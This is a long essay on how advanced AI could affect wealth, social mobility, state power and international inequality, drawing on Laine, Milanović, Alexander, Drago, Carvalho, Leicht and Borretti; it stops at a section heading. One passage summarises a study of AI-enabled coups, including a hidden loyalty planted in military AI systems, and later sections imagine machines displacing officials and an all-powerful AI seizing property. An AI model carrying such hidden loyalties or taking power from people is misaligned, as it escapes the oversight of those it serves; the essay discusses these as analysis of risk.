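Even in Laine's best case, ambitious people would have little to do. He imagines a society like Norway, but much richer and more unequal, with AI in place of oil, where everyone lives very well and perhaps forever. People could still compete for standing among their friends or in local politics, but few without a lot of capital could affect the wider world. A family's importance would depend on something that happened before AGI, such as an uncle having worked at OpenAI. In a worse case, a few AI trillionaires would form a permanent aristocracy with almost unlimited power.

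Neither picture requires material poverty. Laine calculates that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad, their wealth would have to double 16 times, or grow about 65,000-fold, before the gift could provide $500,000 for every person on Earth. That would take four years if their wealth doubled every three months and 160 years if it doubled every ten years, so how comfortable this future is depends heavily on how fast the economy grows.

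### Would ranks really freeze?

Suppose a person starts with wealth W₀, earns a return r each year and reinvests a fraction s of it. After t years the person has

W = W₀ × (1 + s × r)^t

If s and r are the same for everyone, every fortune grows by the same factor and nobody overtakes anybody else. But people save different amounts, as Trammell and Patel stress. At a return of 20%, someone who starts with $100,000 and reinvests 90% of the return would take about 33 years to overtake someone who starts with $1 million and reinvests half. Marriages, gifts and bad bets would also change people's ranks, so "frozen" is too strong a word for the middle and top of the distribution.

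It fits the bottom better, because someone with neither savings nor a wage has nothing to compound.

So far, AI has often helped less skilled workers catch up. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh 2026) describes a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents in which AI assistance raised productivity by 15% overall and by around 30% among less experienced and less skilled agents. Agents with two months' experience did as well as others with six. In a separate randomised experiment, AI closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers. These results don't refute Laine, because they come from jobs that still need a person. They may show an early stage of what he describes. If a novice using AI can match a veteran, employers have less reason to pay for the veteran's skill, and eventually they may not need the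 novice either.

### The "permanent underclass"

According to 格隆's Chinese essay *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念* (2026), Americans first spoke of a "permanent underclass" in the 1960s, meaning factory workers whom post-war automation had left behind. During 2025 the phrase became a running joke on the social network X, usually as a reason to make money quickly before AI made that impossible. The joke added a deadline to Laine's earlier argument about a "future underclass" and a "permanent aristocracy".

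Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used the word seriously in a January 2026 essay, which the Substack writer Jatin Modi quotes. Amodei warned that AI could produce "an unemployed or very-low-wage 'underclass'", with the least skilled workers losing their jobs first. He was worried about poverty and unemployment, which could occur even in a society where some people still moved up and down the social ladder.

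The phrase reached a much wider public at the end of April, when the journalist Jasmine Sun wrote about it in the New York Times. RealClearMarkets' *Silicon Valley Is Bracing for a Permanent Underclass* (2026) reproduces her opening, in which most of the people she knows in the AI industry think "the median person is screwed". Sun (2026) says in *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* that she interviewed more than 50 researchers, economists and policy specialists. In the text that the news site CuencaHighLife reposted, she reports that engineers, investors, left-wingers and libertarians broadly agree that AI will reduce economic mobility and move wealth and power to AI companies and existing owners. She also found, as 格隆 recounts, that people who were gloomy in private became optimistic once she turned on the microphone. That makes the fear hard to dismiss as a pose, but it shows only what one industry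 believes, not whether the belief is right.

Some of the anxiety comes from people who are already rich by most standards. Deedy Das, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, wrote on X that about 10,000 people from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia could now retire, while others earning less than $500,000 a year could work all their lives and never have enough money to do so. But Sun told the New Yorker, as quoted by Moneywise, that many tech workers "can't find even a normal salary" while a few receive unprecedented pay.

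The industry has since tried to play the idea down. The economics blogger Noah Smith, quoted in *AI's permanent underclass problem*, called it a bad sales pitch to tell people that a technology may put them and their descendants on welfare permanently and may also wipe out humanity. In September Anish Acharya, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, dismissed the underclass as an absurd, dark fantasy. IT之家's *硅谷知名风投A16z合伙人* (2026) reports his reasons: about 20 influential companies compete at each level of the AI industry, several coding products have succeeded where people expected a single winner, and hospitals are still hiring radiologists. This is decent evidence that no underclass is forming yet, but it has little bearing on Laine's argument, which applies only once companies no longer need founders or radiologists.

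### Milanović and Gilman on the class that has both

In *The End Of Upward Mobility* (2026), the economist Branko Milanović and the historian Nils Gilman examine how today's upper class came about. They begin with James Burnham, an American political theorist who predicted in 1941 that managers would take control of industry from its owners. Managers did rise, but by becoming owners themselves.

The result is a group that Milanović calls homoploutic, from the Greek for "same" and "wealth". Its members are in the top tenth of the population for income from work, income from capital and total income. They make up about 3% of Americans, compared with less than 1% of Mexicans. In Mexico the rich mostly don't work for wages, and successful doctors and lawyers own too little to count among the leading capitalists. The American share has grown steadily since the early 1980s, while income inequality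 rose and children's economic position came to depend more on their parents'. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove causation.

Having both kinds of income protects these families, who can live on their salaries in a bad year for shares and on their investments if they lose a job. The Italian version of the essay, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), puts their average capital income at $20,548 a person, or about $82,000 for a family of four. A family in the top 1% of capital owners gets almost $400,000. About 60% of American households have negligible capital income.

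Full automation would end the average homoploutic family's salary but leave its investments. The family could live on the remaining $82,000 a year, though it might have to move to a cheaper house, and it would be much further behind the largest owners of capital. If returns rose sharply, it might gain overall. Fortune (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley analysts lean towards the more optimistic view. They argue that affluent Americans "may be safer than advertised" because they own so many shares, even though median pay in the occupations most exposed to AI is $97,000, more than double that in the least exposed. That holds for the group on average, but a young lawyer with a high salary and student debts is exposed to AI and has no shares to fall back on.

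Milanović and Gilman think the forty-year arrangement in which the same people held the best jobs and received much of the financial income is ending. Their essay builds on an earlier one by Milanović, *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, in which he was less gloomy about this class. He allowed that it might grow, since its members could use their high incomes to buy stakes in the most profitable companies. He placed perhaps thousands of extraordinarily rich people above this class, and below it low-paid service workers and then a "surplus population" living on public payments and cheap entertainment. Some mobility survives in this sketch, but service workers mostly move down, because a machine might replace them at any time.

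Milanović and Gilman add to Laine's essay by describing the route to social mobility that he expects to vanish. In the United States, people have moved up by turning high pay into capital. Someone who has finished doing that before wages collapse is in a much better position than someone who has only started.

### Alexander's doubts

Scott Alexander replied to Laine on Astral Codex Ten with eight reasons why the prediction might fail. Two of them are that property might stop mattering, either because AI kills everyone or because it is benevolent and powerful enough to level people's fortunes by itself. Alexander is pessimistic about the benevolent version, because AI companies have every reason to build systems that obey them, governments have every reason to demand systems that obey the government, and neither gains by letting a system follow its own moral judgement.

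He rightly gives more weight to ordinary politics. Voters who tolerate billionaires because they bring growth might not tolerate immortal, unemployed ones. Power might also be spread among several AI companies and many smaller organisations, so that, as today, no group was strong enough to overthrow the government. Alexander thinks it "pretty likely" that governments would then tax wealth until r was below g, and that equality would eventually follow.

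The tax needed may be smaller than it sounds. Suppose all income comes from capital, everyone saves half of it, the return is 20%, and the government takes a quarter of the return and pays it out equally. The gap between a large fortune and the average one, measured in multiples of the average, then halves about every 30 years. A family with a thousand times the average would have about twice the average after three centuries. The tax must be higher if the rich save more. An owner who reinvests 90% of what is left after tax, in an economy where average wealth grows by 10% a year, keeps pulling ahead unless the tax exceeds about 44% of the return.

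Laine would reply that governments may no longer answer to voters by then. This is his main disagreement with Alexander, and neither man has much evidence about it. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* points towards Alexander's side, at least for the transition years. It predicts that voters would be furious at being shut out of a booming economy and might stop the boom before it arrived.

Alexander's point about children is weaker, as he admits. Splitting a fortune among four children each generation leaves each heir a quarter of it, then a sixteenth. But if the owner earns 20% a year and spends half of that return, the fortune becomes 17 times larger in 30 years, and each of the four children starts with more than four times what the parent had. A tycoon who used artificial wombs to have a thousand children would dilute the fortune, but the families of tycoons who didn't would stay rich.

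The remaining doubts are about whether large, lasting gaps in wealth would matter, or would fall between the groups people expect. Alexander pictures plutocrats settling together on a planet of their own, or ruling colonies and competing to attract residents. If machines supplied everything, the rich would have little left to buy except prestige goods, such as antiques or land on Earth. People might also live in virtual worlds where anyone could be the richest person around. These are guesses about a very distant future, and Alexander presents them as science fiction.

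### Half of a basic income

His most original suggestion is that the deepest divide might run between generations. He imagines a universal basic income of $50,000 a year and a return, in the first few years, of about a thousandfold a year. Someone who invests half of the first payment has

$25,000 × 1,000 = $25 million

at the start of the second year. A friend who spent everything has only the next $50,000, so the saver is 500 times richer. Meanwhile a billionaire has become a trillionaire. The billionaire's fortune was 40,000 times the saver's investment at the beginning and it is 40,000 times as large a year later. Saving half the payment lifts a person far above others who began with nothing, and brings them no closer to the top.

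At such returns, a person who starts saving one year later, with the same habits, has about a thousandth as much. At a return of 5%, starting one year earlier makes a difference of only about 7% after three decades. Alexander extends the thought to a galaxy with 8 billion people from before the change and 92 billion born later. The older group, including people who were poor when the change came, would have had a thousand years to compound their savings and would look like gods to the newcomers.

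All of this depends on the basic income staying at $50,000 while the economy grows enormously. If total output also grew a thousandfold and the basic income rose with it, the second payment would be $50 million. The saver's $25 million would then be worth half a year's income, too little to create a new caste. Over a thousand years of saving half, with returns no higher than growth, the older person would build up 500 years' worth of payments, which is still a big lead. So how the benefit is indexed could affect the gap between generations more than how much anyone saves. Ordinary people would also need access to investments with that return, and today the general public cannot buy equity in many of the fastest-growing AI companies because it is restricted.

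### Does rank matter if everyone is well off?

Relative mobility is a strange thing to want more of, because one person can move up the ranking only if somebody else moves down. It is valuable today partly because it helps put capable people in jobs where they can benefit others, such as surgery. Full automation would largely remove that reason, since machines would do those jobs better.

The remaining reasons are about fairness, self-respect and power. Das's post suggests that very high pay doesn't stop people comparing themselves with richer neighbours, although workers in San Francisco may be unusually competitive. Milanović thinks it naïve to expect cash to make a surplus population content, and fears that ambitious politicians or rival magnates would exploit the discontent. Alexander's separate planets would ease the discontent that comes from envy, because people who never meet anyone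 richer have fewer painful comparisons to make. But colonists whose planet belongs to somebody else would still be dependent, and would stay comfortable only as long as the owner wished or another planet would take them in.

Laine thinks the loss goes beyond either of these. People who started without money or power have often been the ones to change the world, since those who had them had little reason to. A society that such people could no longer change would seem dead to him, even if nobody in it was poor. Even someone who only wants comfort has reason to worry if high rank also brings control of the government, because people at the bottom would then have no way to protect what they had.

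### Is this the last chance?

Laine thinks the present may be the last great opportunity for human ambition, and he wants people to use it on something that matters, including keeping society open to change. The popular version of the argument instead ends with advice to get rich now. Laine accepts that personal finances will matter more than usual over the next two to ten years, but he would be sad if a reader responded by joining a quantitative trading firm.

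The claim that people must change class "now or never" needs more than Laine's premises. Besides the usual conditions that savings keep their value and governments leave the distribution of wealth alone, wages have to end soon, and a person's efforts before then have to be enough to change their class. Saving an extra $10,000 a year for five years adds up to $50,000 before any return, while the average household in the poorer half of Americans is almost $2.5 million short of the top tenth. The people who could change class in time are mostly those with a start-up to sell or an offer from an AI company, and few of them are at the bottom now. Extra savings would make everyone else more comfortable but wouldn't move them into a higher class.

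Alexander's example also implies a later deadline for saving. If everyone received a basic income and could invest it at the going return, $25,000 saved from the first payment would do as well as $25,000 saved from the last wage. People who had saved nothing by the end of paid work would then lose very little, provided they saved during the first year of payments. Those who started later would end up with much less.

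The deadline also might not come. If someone drops out of medical school at 22 to try to make a fortune before 2030, and hospitals still need doctors in 2050, they will have given up a career because of a date that nobody could have known.

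## Governments that no longer need their citizens, and countries without AI of their own

Laine and Alexander disagree about whether governments would still answer to voters who no longer worked. Laine and Luke Drago later argued in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, that a government that got its revenue from AI companies would lose its reason to invest in its people, as the rulers of some oil states have. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse than countries with more varied economies. Political scientists call a country that lives on income from such resources a rentier state.

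### Why governments invest in people

Governments in most rich countries get most of their money from taxes on what people earn and spend, so they gain when their citizens become more productive. Drago and Laine think this explains much of what people value in those countries, including good schools, honest courts and free speech.

Schools show how the reasoning works. Let C be the cost of educating a child, ΔY the amount that education adds to lifetime earnings, and τ the tax rate. P is whatever else the government gets out of it, such as votes or a quieter country. Paying for the school is in the government's interest if

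τ × ΔY + P > C

If an education costs $100,000 and adds $400,000 to lifetime earnings, a 30% tax on the added earnings brings in $120,000, so the education pays for itself even when P is zero. If machines cut the gain in earnings to $50,000, the tax brings in only $15,000, and P has to be worth at least $85,000. These numbers are invented, but P has to be larger whenever education adds less to earnings, and after full automation it would have to justify the whole cost.

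Drago and Laine accept the common reply that parents will always want human teachers, but they say somebody still has to fund the school, and parents without wages couldn't.

The government's money would come from companies instead. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine expect AI companies to push that share up. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho adds that income tax revenue would collapse just when unemployed people needed more help. The government would have to make a deal with the AI companies, which would then have a say in its spending.

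Some of the remaining wealth might also be hard to tax. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and pays tax on its profits, its workers' wages and the things it buys. If the family converts the factory to make robots, and the robots grow its food and clean its house, nothing is sold and those taxes raise no money. A government could still tax the factory itself, so the example is more a reason to change the tax system than proof that the revenue would disappear.

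### Armies, strikes and the vote

P might shrink too, because rulers have needed people for more than taxes. Drago and Laine take an example from a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues on bronze and iron. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors had bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm a whole infantry, and when armies grew, power spread out and economic inequality fell. Robot soldiers would return military power to whoever could afford the equipment.

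Workers have also had power because they could stop working. Carvalho follows a well-known account in which European elites of the 19th and 20th centuries gave ordinary people the vote to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened production and the elites' safety. If factories didn't need workers, a strike would threaten very little. He thinks even feudal lords and their subjects depended on each other more than people would in such an economy. A lord needed peasants, a blacksmith and a clerk, and he lived among them, while an owner served by machines could live entirely apart from everyone else.

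Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduce it. This supports one step in the argument, that governments can use AI to suppress protest, but China was already not a democracy when it bought the systems.

Carvalho presents all this as an unlikely worst case. Part of it depends on a few companies controlling the best AI, which would let them punish a firm or a whole country by cutting off its access. That threat would mostly disappear if AI became cheap enough for anyone to run. But the elite would still not depend on workers, because cheap AI would replace them just as well.

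He describes a gradual change that nobody plans, but a small group might also take power deliberately. A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them may refuse or warn others. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), describe three ways around this. A head of state could insist on military AI systems that obey only one person. Someone inside an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later adopts. Or a few people could keep the strongest AI to themselves and use it to plan the takeover.

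No one has carried out a coup like this, so the argument that one could happen rests on reasoning about what soldiers and officials do today. Citizens would struggle to reverse one. Drago and Laine similarly argue that trusting one well-meaning ruler with AI would leave nobody able to act if that ruler or a successor turned out to be corrupt.

### What happened in countries with oil

The best available test of the theory is how rulers have behaved when their money came from oil and minerals. Jeffrey Frankel observes in *Is a Natural Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?* that many oil producers in the Middle East and Africa have not become as prosperous as some East Asian countries with hardly any resources. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals that Drago and Laine value at more than $24 trillion, yet about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in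 2024. Norway invested its oil income in a fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person.

A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* fairly objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to prove anything. Drago and Laine say the curse is taking hold when a government's revenue starts to look like a rentier state's, but even that warning sign doesn't distinguish the two countries, since Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Congo gets about a third from mining.

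Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the early 1970s, each had a single autocrat for decades, and both received just over $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor while the president's circle kept the money.

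Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share wealth when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan, for example, faced a serious threat and built a welfare state. Drago and Laine doubt that fear would have the same effect with AI, because a government with good enough surveillance and armed drones would have little to fear, and a ruler who shares out of fear can stop when the fear passes.

The comparison also weakens the common hope that an enormously rich elite would look after everyone because doing so would cost so little. Equatorial Guinea's rulers didn't build enough clinics, though they could have afforded to. AI might make looking after people far cheaper, so the hope isn't foolish, but so far the ability to pay hasn't been enough.

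Some researchers doubt that the resource curse exists. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte argued in 2008 that earlier studies had measured resource wealth badly. Those studies often measured resource exports as a share of the economy, and that share will be high in a country whose other industries have failed, even if it has little oil. When they looked instead at the value of resources in the ground, they found that countries with more resources tended to grow faster.

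Comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark can't show what oil did to Saudi Arabia, which might have been a monarchy anyway. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo addressed this problem by following individual countries over time, in some cases back to the 19th century. They found no general tendency for a country to become less democratic as it came to rely more on resources.

Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross re-examined the same data in 2014 and found that oil did become an obstacle to democracy, but only from about 1980. Foreign companies took much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil industries and kept the money. If that explanation is right, the danger comes from rulers controlling the income directly, and a country whose AI profits go to private shareholders would be in a different position from one whose government owns the AI. Shareholders could still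 buy influence, but they would compete for it with one another and with voters.

A country's politics before it finds oil also seem to matter. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. Before it found oil, Norway had been a stable democracy with little corruption since 1905.

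That is encouraging for existing democracies, but Norway's government still needs its citizens. About 70% of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians staff the army, the police and the tax office. No oil state has been able to do without people entirely. The oil evidence therefore shows that rulers with independent income often neglect their citizens and that good institutions can prevent this, but it doesn't show whether those institutions would survive if a government no longer needed its citizens' taxes or work.

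### Could citizens keep their power?

Trammell and Patel reply that power can come from the ability to cause damage as well as from being useful. AI may give more people that ability, for instance by making biological weapons easier to build. In their deliberately extreme example, a worker threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay every year. They hope a society could arrange something milder, in which many people could cause enough trouble to have a say in the laws without being able to bring down the world. They compare this to people going to the gym once work no longer kept them fit.

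The comparison leaves out what makes a strike useful, which is that strikers can stop production, negotiate and start it again the next day. A released virus can't be called off, and it would kill the people it was meant to help. A government would also have a strong reason to watch everyone who might make one. Milder disruption, such as blocking roads, is easier to negotiate over but also easier for robot police to stop.

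Trammell and Patel's other point is stronger. The countries that matter most already have elections, and as long as those elections decide who governs, voters can tax the owners of machines. Trammell and Patel think this would be easier than taxing workers is now, because the state would no longer have to reward effort and because people resent inherited fortunes more than high salaries.

*The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (Boix, 2023) gives some historical support for expecting democracies to last. Boix compared income, inequality and type of government across the world from 1900 to 2017. Dictatorships are rare among rich countries, and inequality does less harm to democracy as a country gets richer. One reason is that an extra dollar matters less to rich people in a rich country, so they would lose more by fighting to stop a vote than by losing it and paying higher taxes. Elected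 politicians also have to respond when a new technology hurts most voters, perhaps by retraining them or by blocking the technology.

However, Boix notes that the rich dictatorships are mainly oil exporters. They became wealthy without needing skilled workers, which is the situation Drago and Laine fear. Boix says companies supported public education partly because they needed trained staff, and he worries that AI companies with few employees might oppose paying for it. Money already buys more political influence than it did. The richest 0.01% of American households gave between 10% and 15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40% in 2012.

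Democracy in rich countries is more likely to survive the early years of automation than Carvalho's worst case suggests, because these countries will start with working institutions and their governments will still need voters for a while. The risk is greater later, when an elected government has machines that could keep it in office after it loses an election. Citizens would do better to get any protections they want against that while soldiers and officials are still people.

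### The end of catch-up growth

In a country with no major AI company, the government may still care about its citizens but lose the means to help them. Wages and income tax revenue could fall there as they would in the United States, while the profits went abroad. Carvalho points out that an AI company could put its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its local branches for using it, so that it reported hardly any profit in the countries where it had customers.

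Poor countries would also lose their usual way of becoming richer. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because copying a technique is easier than inventing it. Poor countries have many workers with little equipment, so when a company opens a clothing factory there, it gets cheap labour, the workers produce much more than before, and wages rise as other companies follow. If robots can do the sewing, the company saves little by going where wages are low. Boix expects many factories to move back near their customers to save on transport. Trammell and Patel conclude that countries' relative incomes would stay roughly as set by their initial capital per person.

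Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, show how a whole country could become poorer in absolute terms. In their simplest model, a poor country owns no capital and lives by selling the products of its labour. If k is the world's capital per worker and α is capital's share of income, then in suitable units

output per worker = k^α

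wage = (1 − α) × k^α

Automation raises α, which increases output as long as k is above 1 but reduces the share that goes to workers. For a small change, the wage falls if k is less than e^(1/(1−α)), which is about 4.5 when α is one third. With k at 3, a rise in α from one third to one half increases world output per worker by 20% but cuts the wage by 10%, so a country that has only labour to sell becomes 10% poorer.

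A government could tax the winners and compensate the losers if both lived in its country, but no government can make American shareholders compensate textile workers in Bangladesh.

This result holds only in the short run. Higher returns would encourage people to build more machines, and those machines would raise the demand for the work that people still did. If k rose until the return on capital was back at its old level, the wage in this example would be 62% higher than at the start. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that the recovery might not happen if land or natural resources were scarce, because the owners of those resources could capture the gains instead. Building more machines also wouldn't help workers much under full automation, because each new machine would replace workers rather than give them something to work with.

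Natural resources probably couldn't replace the income poor countries would lose if their cheap labour were no longer needed. American companies are building some data centres in the Gulf states because of the energy available there. But owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of world income, according to Trammell and Patel, who cite Eden and Kuruc. Even if the poorer half of humanity owned every mine, oil field and piece of farmland on Earth, that 5% would give them an average income of a tenth of the world average. They actually own much less. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's resources, for example.

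Better technology could also reduce demand for some resources, which would hurt countries that depend on exporting them. Korinek and Stiglitz mention oil exporters that use their earnings to buy food. Producers of rare metals, however, might do very well, and if machines eventually replaced labour completely while resources stayed scarce, resource owners could receive most of the gains. A small country with a lot of the right mineral may therefore have good prospects, but that won't help most people in countries that now rely on cheap labour to attract investment.

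### Middle powers and access to AI

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, a 2026 essay in Asterisk magazine, Anton Leicht thinks people in San Francisco should worry less about a permanent American underclass and more about people in countries with no leading AI developer. He counts 193 such countries, and their people, unlike Americans, can't vote for a government that taxes or restrains the AI companies. He also doubts that a permanent American underclass will form, partly because economists disagree about whether AI will replace workers or mostly move them to other jobs.

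Leicht is concerned mainly with "middle powers" such as Germany, Japan and Italy, which have a lot to lose. They might not become poor, since he expects their economies to keep growing at about today's pace. But he expects the countries with the best AI to pull so far ahead that the money from selling a Japanese machine or a Milanese suit buys less and less of what the world produces. Eventually the middle powers might also be unable to defend themselves.

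Access to the best systems is central to his argument. He reports that when Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos model in April 2026, the first list included no foreign firms or governments, and the US government objected when the company wanted to expand it. Later that year, he writes, the US government used export controls that effectively cut off worldwide access to another Anthropic model. Even a two-month delay can matter in a contest such as cyberattack and defence, where success depends on having better AI than the opponent.

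Leicht expects countries to find it harder to stay close behind, because the computing power for advanced models keeps getting more expensive and Chinese companies seem to be giving up publishing theirs. He may be wrong about the Chinese companies. If they keep publishing models that anyone with enough computers can run, a country that Washington cuts off might fall only months behind.

Leicht advises governments not to shut out American AI to protect weaker local versions. Firms that must use worse tools become less competitive, and then they need protection too. He would rather countries offer sites and electricity for American data centres in exchange for guaranteed access, and build up things that AI companies can't easily get elsewhere, such as the Dutch company ASML's chip-making machines. He admits that none of these advantages would be permanent. His plan also makes a country more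 dependent on the United States, so it offers little protection if American politics goes wrong.

### Would another citizenship help?

A person's income already depends heavily on their country. In *Global Inequality of Opportunity* (2015), Milanović divided each country's people into a hundred income groups and compared the groups across the world. Two facts about the country where people lived, its average income and how unequally that income was distributed, accounted for more than half of the differences in income. Family background, effort, luck and everything else accounted for the rest.

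Much of that advantage comes through wages. A bus driver in Stockholm earns far more than a similarly skilled one in Delhi. Full automation would remove the wage advantage and leave whatever the country gives its residents or citizens, such as health care, legal protection and perhaps an income. Citizenship could be worth more than it is now if governments shared generously with their own people and gave little to anyone else, but it might be worth very little if they stopped sharing.

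Unlike savings, a claim to public support can benefit a person with no money. It is also much less portable. Someone in Nairobi can buy shares in an American company but can't buy an American's claim to public support.

Boix thinks migration may become the main way for people in poorer countries to escape poverty if AI harms their economies. But few of them could migrate, because rich countries mostly admit people who have a job offer, scarce skills, close relatives there, money to invest or an ancestor from the country. Someone with an Irish grandparent may be able to get a passport cheaply, but most people can't, and a farm worker in Malawi usually has none of these routes.

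Automation could narrow the routes further. Boix argues that ageing rich countries need immigrants to sustain their welfare states, but that holds only while immigrants work and pay taxes. Once machines do the work, new immigrants would be more people to support, and existing citizens would have a financial reason to refuse them. Anyone hoping to immigrate through their profession would probably do better to move while employers still want their skills. Naturalisation often takes five years or more after the move.

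The Gulf states suggest how a government might behave when citizenship brings a share of income that nobody worked for. Only about a tenth of Qatar's population are citizens, and most of the foreigners there have no realistic way to become citizens. New citizens are also an easy group to exclude when there is a fixed amount of money to divide. Since 2024 Kuwait's government has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage.

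Democracies protect citizens better, though not perfectly. In 1968 the British Parliament ended the automatic right to enter Britain for many British passport holders of Asian descent in Kenya. Someone who gains a second nationality and keeps their first, where both countries allow it, at least has another country to go to.

It is also hard to know which country to choose. The United States can tax the leading AI companies, but a small group with control of the best AI would be most dangerous there. Norway has a better record of sharing unearned wealth but has no leading AI company. For someone in a poor or repressive country, moving to either would probably be a large improvement whatever happens with AI. A German who gave up friends, family and a good job to become American would be accepting a certain loss for a better position in one possible future, and could end up worse off in another.

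## When owners lose out as well: the argument that wealth offers no protection

Trammell and Patel, Laine, and Milanović all expect the owners of capital to do well, whatever happens to everyone else. The blogger Fernando Borretti (2026), in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, thinks the owners would lose out just as the workers did, and that the officials who dispossessed them would be next to lose out. He argues that neither land nor shares in an AI company would protect anyone, including billionaires.

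### Three steps from jobless workers to powerless governments

Borretti assumes full automation without trying to prove it. By about 2036 in his story, companies have replaced their staff with machines to raise profits, and a handful of human executives oversee a vast machine workforce. A few doctors might keep their jobs so that patients have a human to blame. The economy wouldn't collapse for lack of customers, because the government would tax the companies to fund welfare, which the unemployed would spend on food and rent.

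The next step in the argument is that owners are no longer needed. In this economy machines do the work, the state has the police and the army, and the few shareholders contribute nothing that a machine couldn't. Aristocrats used to supply an army's officers, but machines could both plan and fight the wars. So when a war threatens the country's survival and the government wants the aircraft factories, the owners can only sue. Officials can transfer ownership by changing some names in a database. At the arms maker Raytheon, for example, generals and members of Congress would sit on the board, and the AI that runs the company would continue building missiles.

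Borretti's final step assumes that countries compete, and that speed and intelligence decide who wins. Presidents and generals have to sleep, and they know only a fraction of the information available to their AI systems. A country that waits for its leader to wake up loses to one whose machines are already counter-attacking. Officials therefore keep their titles while machines make more and more of the decisions, and in his view people may survive, but as pets.

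Whether owners keep their wealth need not depend on whether people control the government. A government run entirely by people could take all the factories, and one run by machines could go on paying dividends for centuries.

### When it pays to take an owner's property

Borretti accepts that governments that respect property usually do better than those that seize it. He thinks this is true only because people create the wealth, and they stop investing and working hard when they expect the state to take the results.

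Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, has a model that makes this exact. He asks when an all-powerful AI would tax people instead of robbing them, and he borrows the reasoning from older theories about dictators, so it fits governments as well. Let S be what the ruler gets by taking everything this year, T the yearly tax the ruler could collect instead, and s what the ruler gets in each later year after a seizure. The ruler values next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's. Taxing is at least as good as seizing if

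δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose a factory earns 100 a year and pays 30 in tax. If a seizure would cut its earnings to 10 a year, the ruler prefers the tax whenever δ is at least 70 ÷ 90, or 0.78. Any ruler who expects to stay in power for a while would meet that condition. If the machines would run exactly as before, s is 100, the left side is zero, and the owner has no protection, however patient the ruler is. The protection fails well before that point, because a seized factory could lose two-thirds of its earnings and still bring in more than the tax did.

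Thompson is fairly optimistic. He finds that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they have nowhere to flee, and the AI cares only about the present. But much of his optimism depends on people being able to refuse to produce something the AI wants, and full automation removes that power. The possibility of leaving would still offer some protection, since rulers who compete for mobile assets have a reason to take less. An owner might move software or patents abroad, but probably not a power station.

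The model leaves out the other costs of a seizure, such as lost elections, court cases and frightened allies.

### What governments have done to owners

American steel companies went through something close to Borretti's scenario. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, and the government gave the mills back. The case offers owners limited reassurance, because the Court objected that Congress hadn't authorised the seizure, and the war didn't threaten America's existence. In 1940, when Britain's survival was in danger, Parliament gave the government sweeping powers over property. The government requisitioned ships, houses and factories, but it paid for them.

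Those owners had votes, lawyers and skills that the war effort needed. Foreign enemies had none of these protections. During the First World War the US government seized German-owned businesses, including the American branch of the drug company Bayer. In 1918 it auctioned the branch to a buyer that went on making aspirin.

Japan's land reform after the Second World War is a better test of whether a state can remove a layer of owners without hurting output. Under the American occupation, the government bought about a third of the country's farmland and sold it to the tenants who already worked it. Inflation soon made the payments to landlords almost worthless. Harvests didn't collapse, because the people who farmed the land stayed on it, much as Borretti's machines would stay in place. However, the reform spared small owners. Absentee landlords lost all their rented land, while a landlord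 who lived in the village could usually keep about a hectare.

In an earlier Japanese case, a class that had lost its military function still received some compensation. The samurai were hereditary warriors who lived on official stipends. Once the government had a conscript army, it no longer needed them, and in 1876 it replaced the stipends with bonds that paid most of them much less. Some rebelled the next year, and the conscripts defeated them.

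Albertus and Menaldo (2012), in *If You're Against Them You're With Us*, found that Latin American autocrats who seized property from the established elite between 1950 and 2002 tended to stay in power longer. Wilson and Wright (2015), in *Autocratic Legislatures and Expropriation Risk*, found that legislatures are associated with a lower risk of seizure in dictatorships where a party or group shares power, but with a higher risk where one person dominates. Owners seem to be safest when some organisation can punish a ruler for seizing their property, and wealth alone doesn't provide such an organisation.

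Borretti is right that governments can dispossess rich people who lack other power, and that production sometimes continues afterwards. He is less convincing when he treats complete seizure as the natural result. Governments have often paid some compensation, exempted small holdings or taken only from particular groups. These precedents may be a weak guide, though, because all of those governments still needed most of their people.

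### How an untouched fortune can stop mattering

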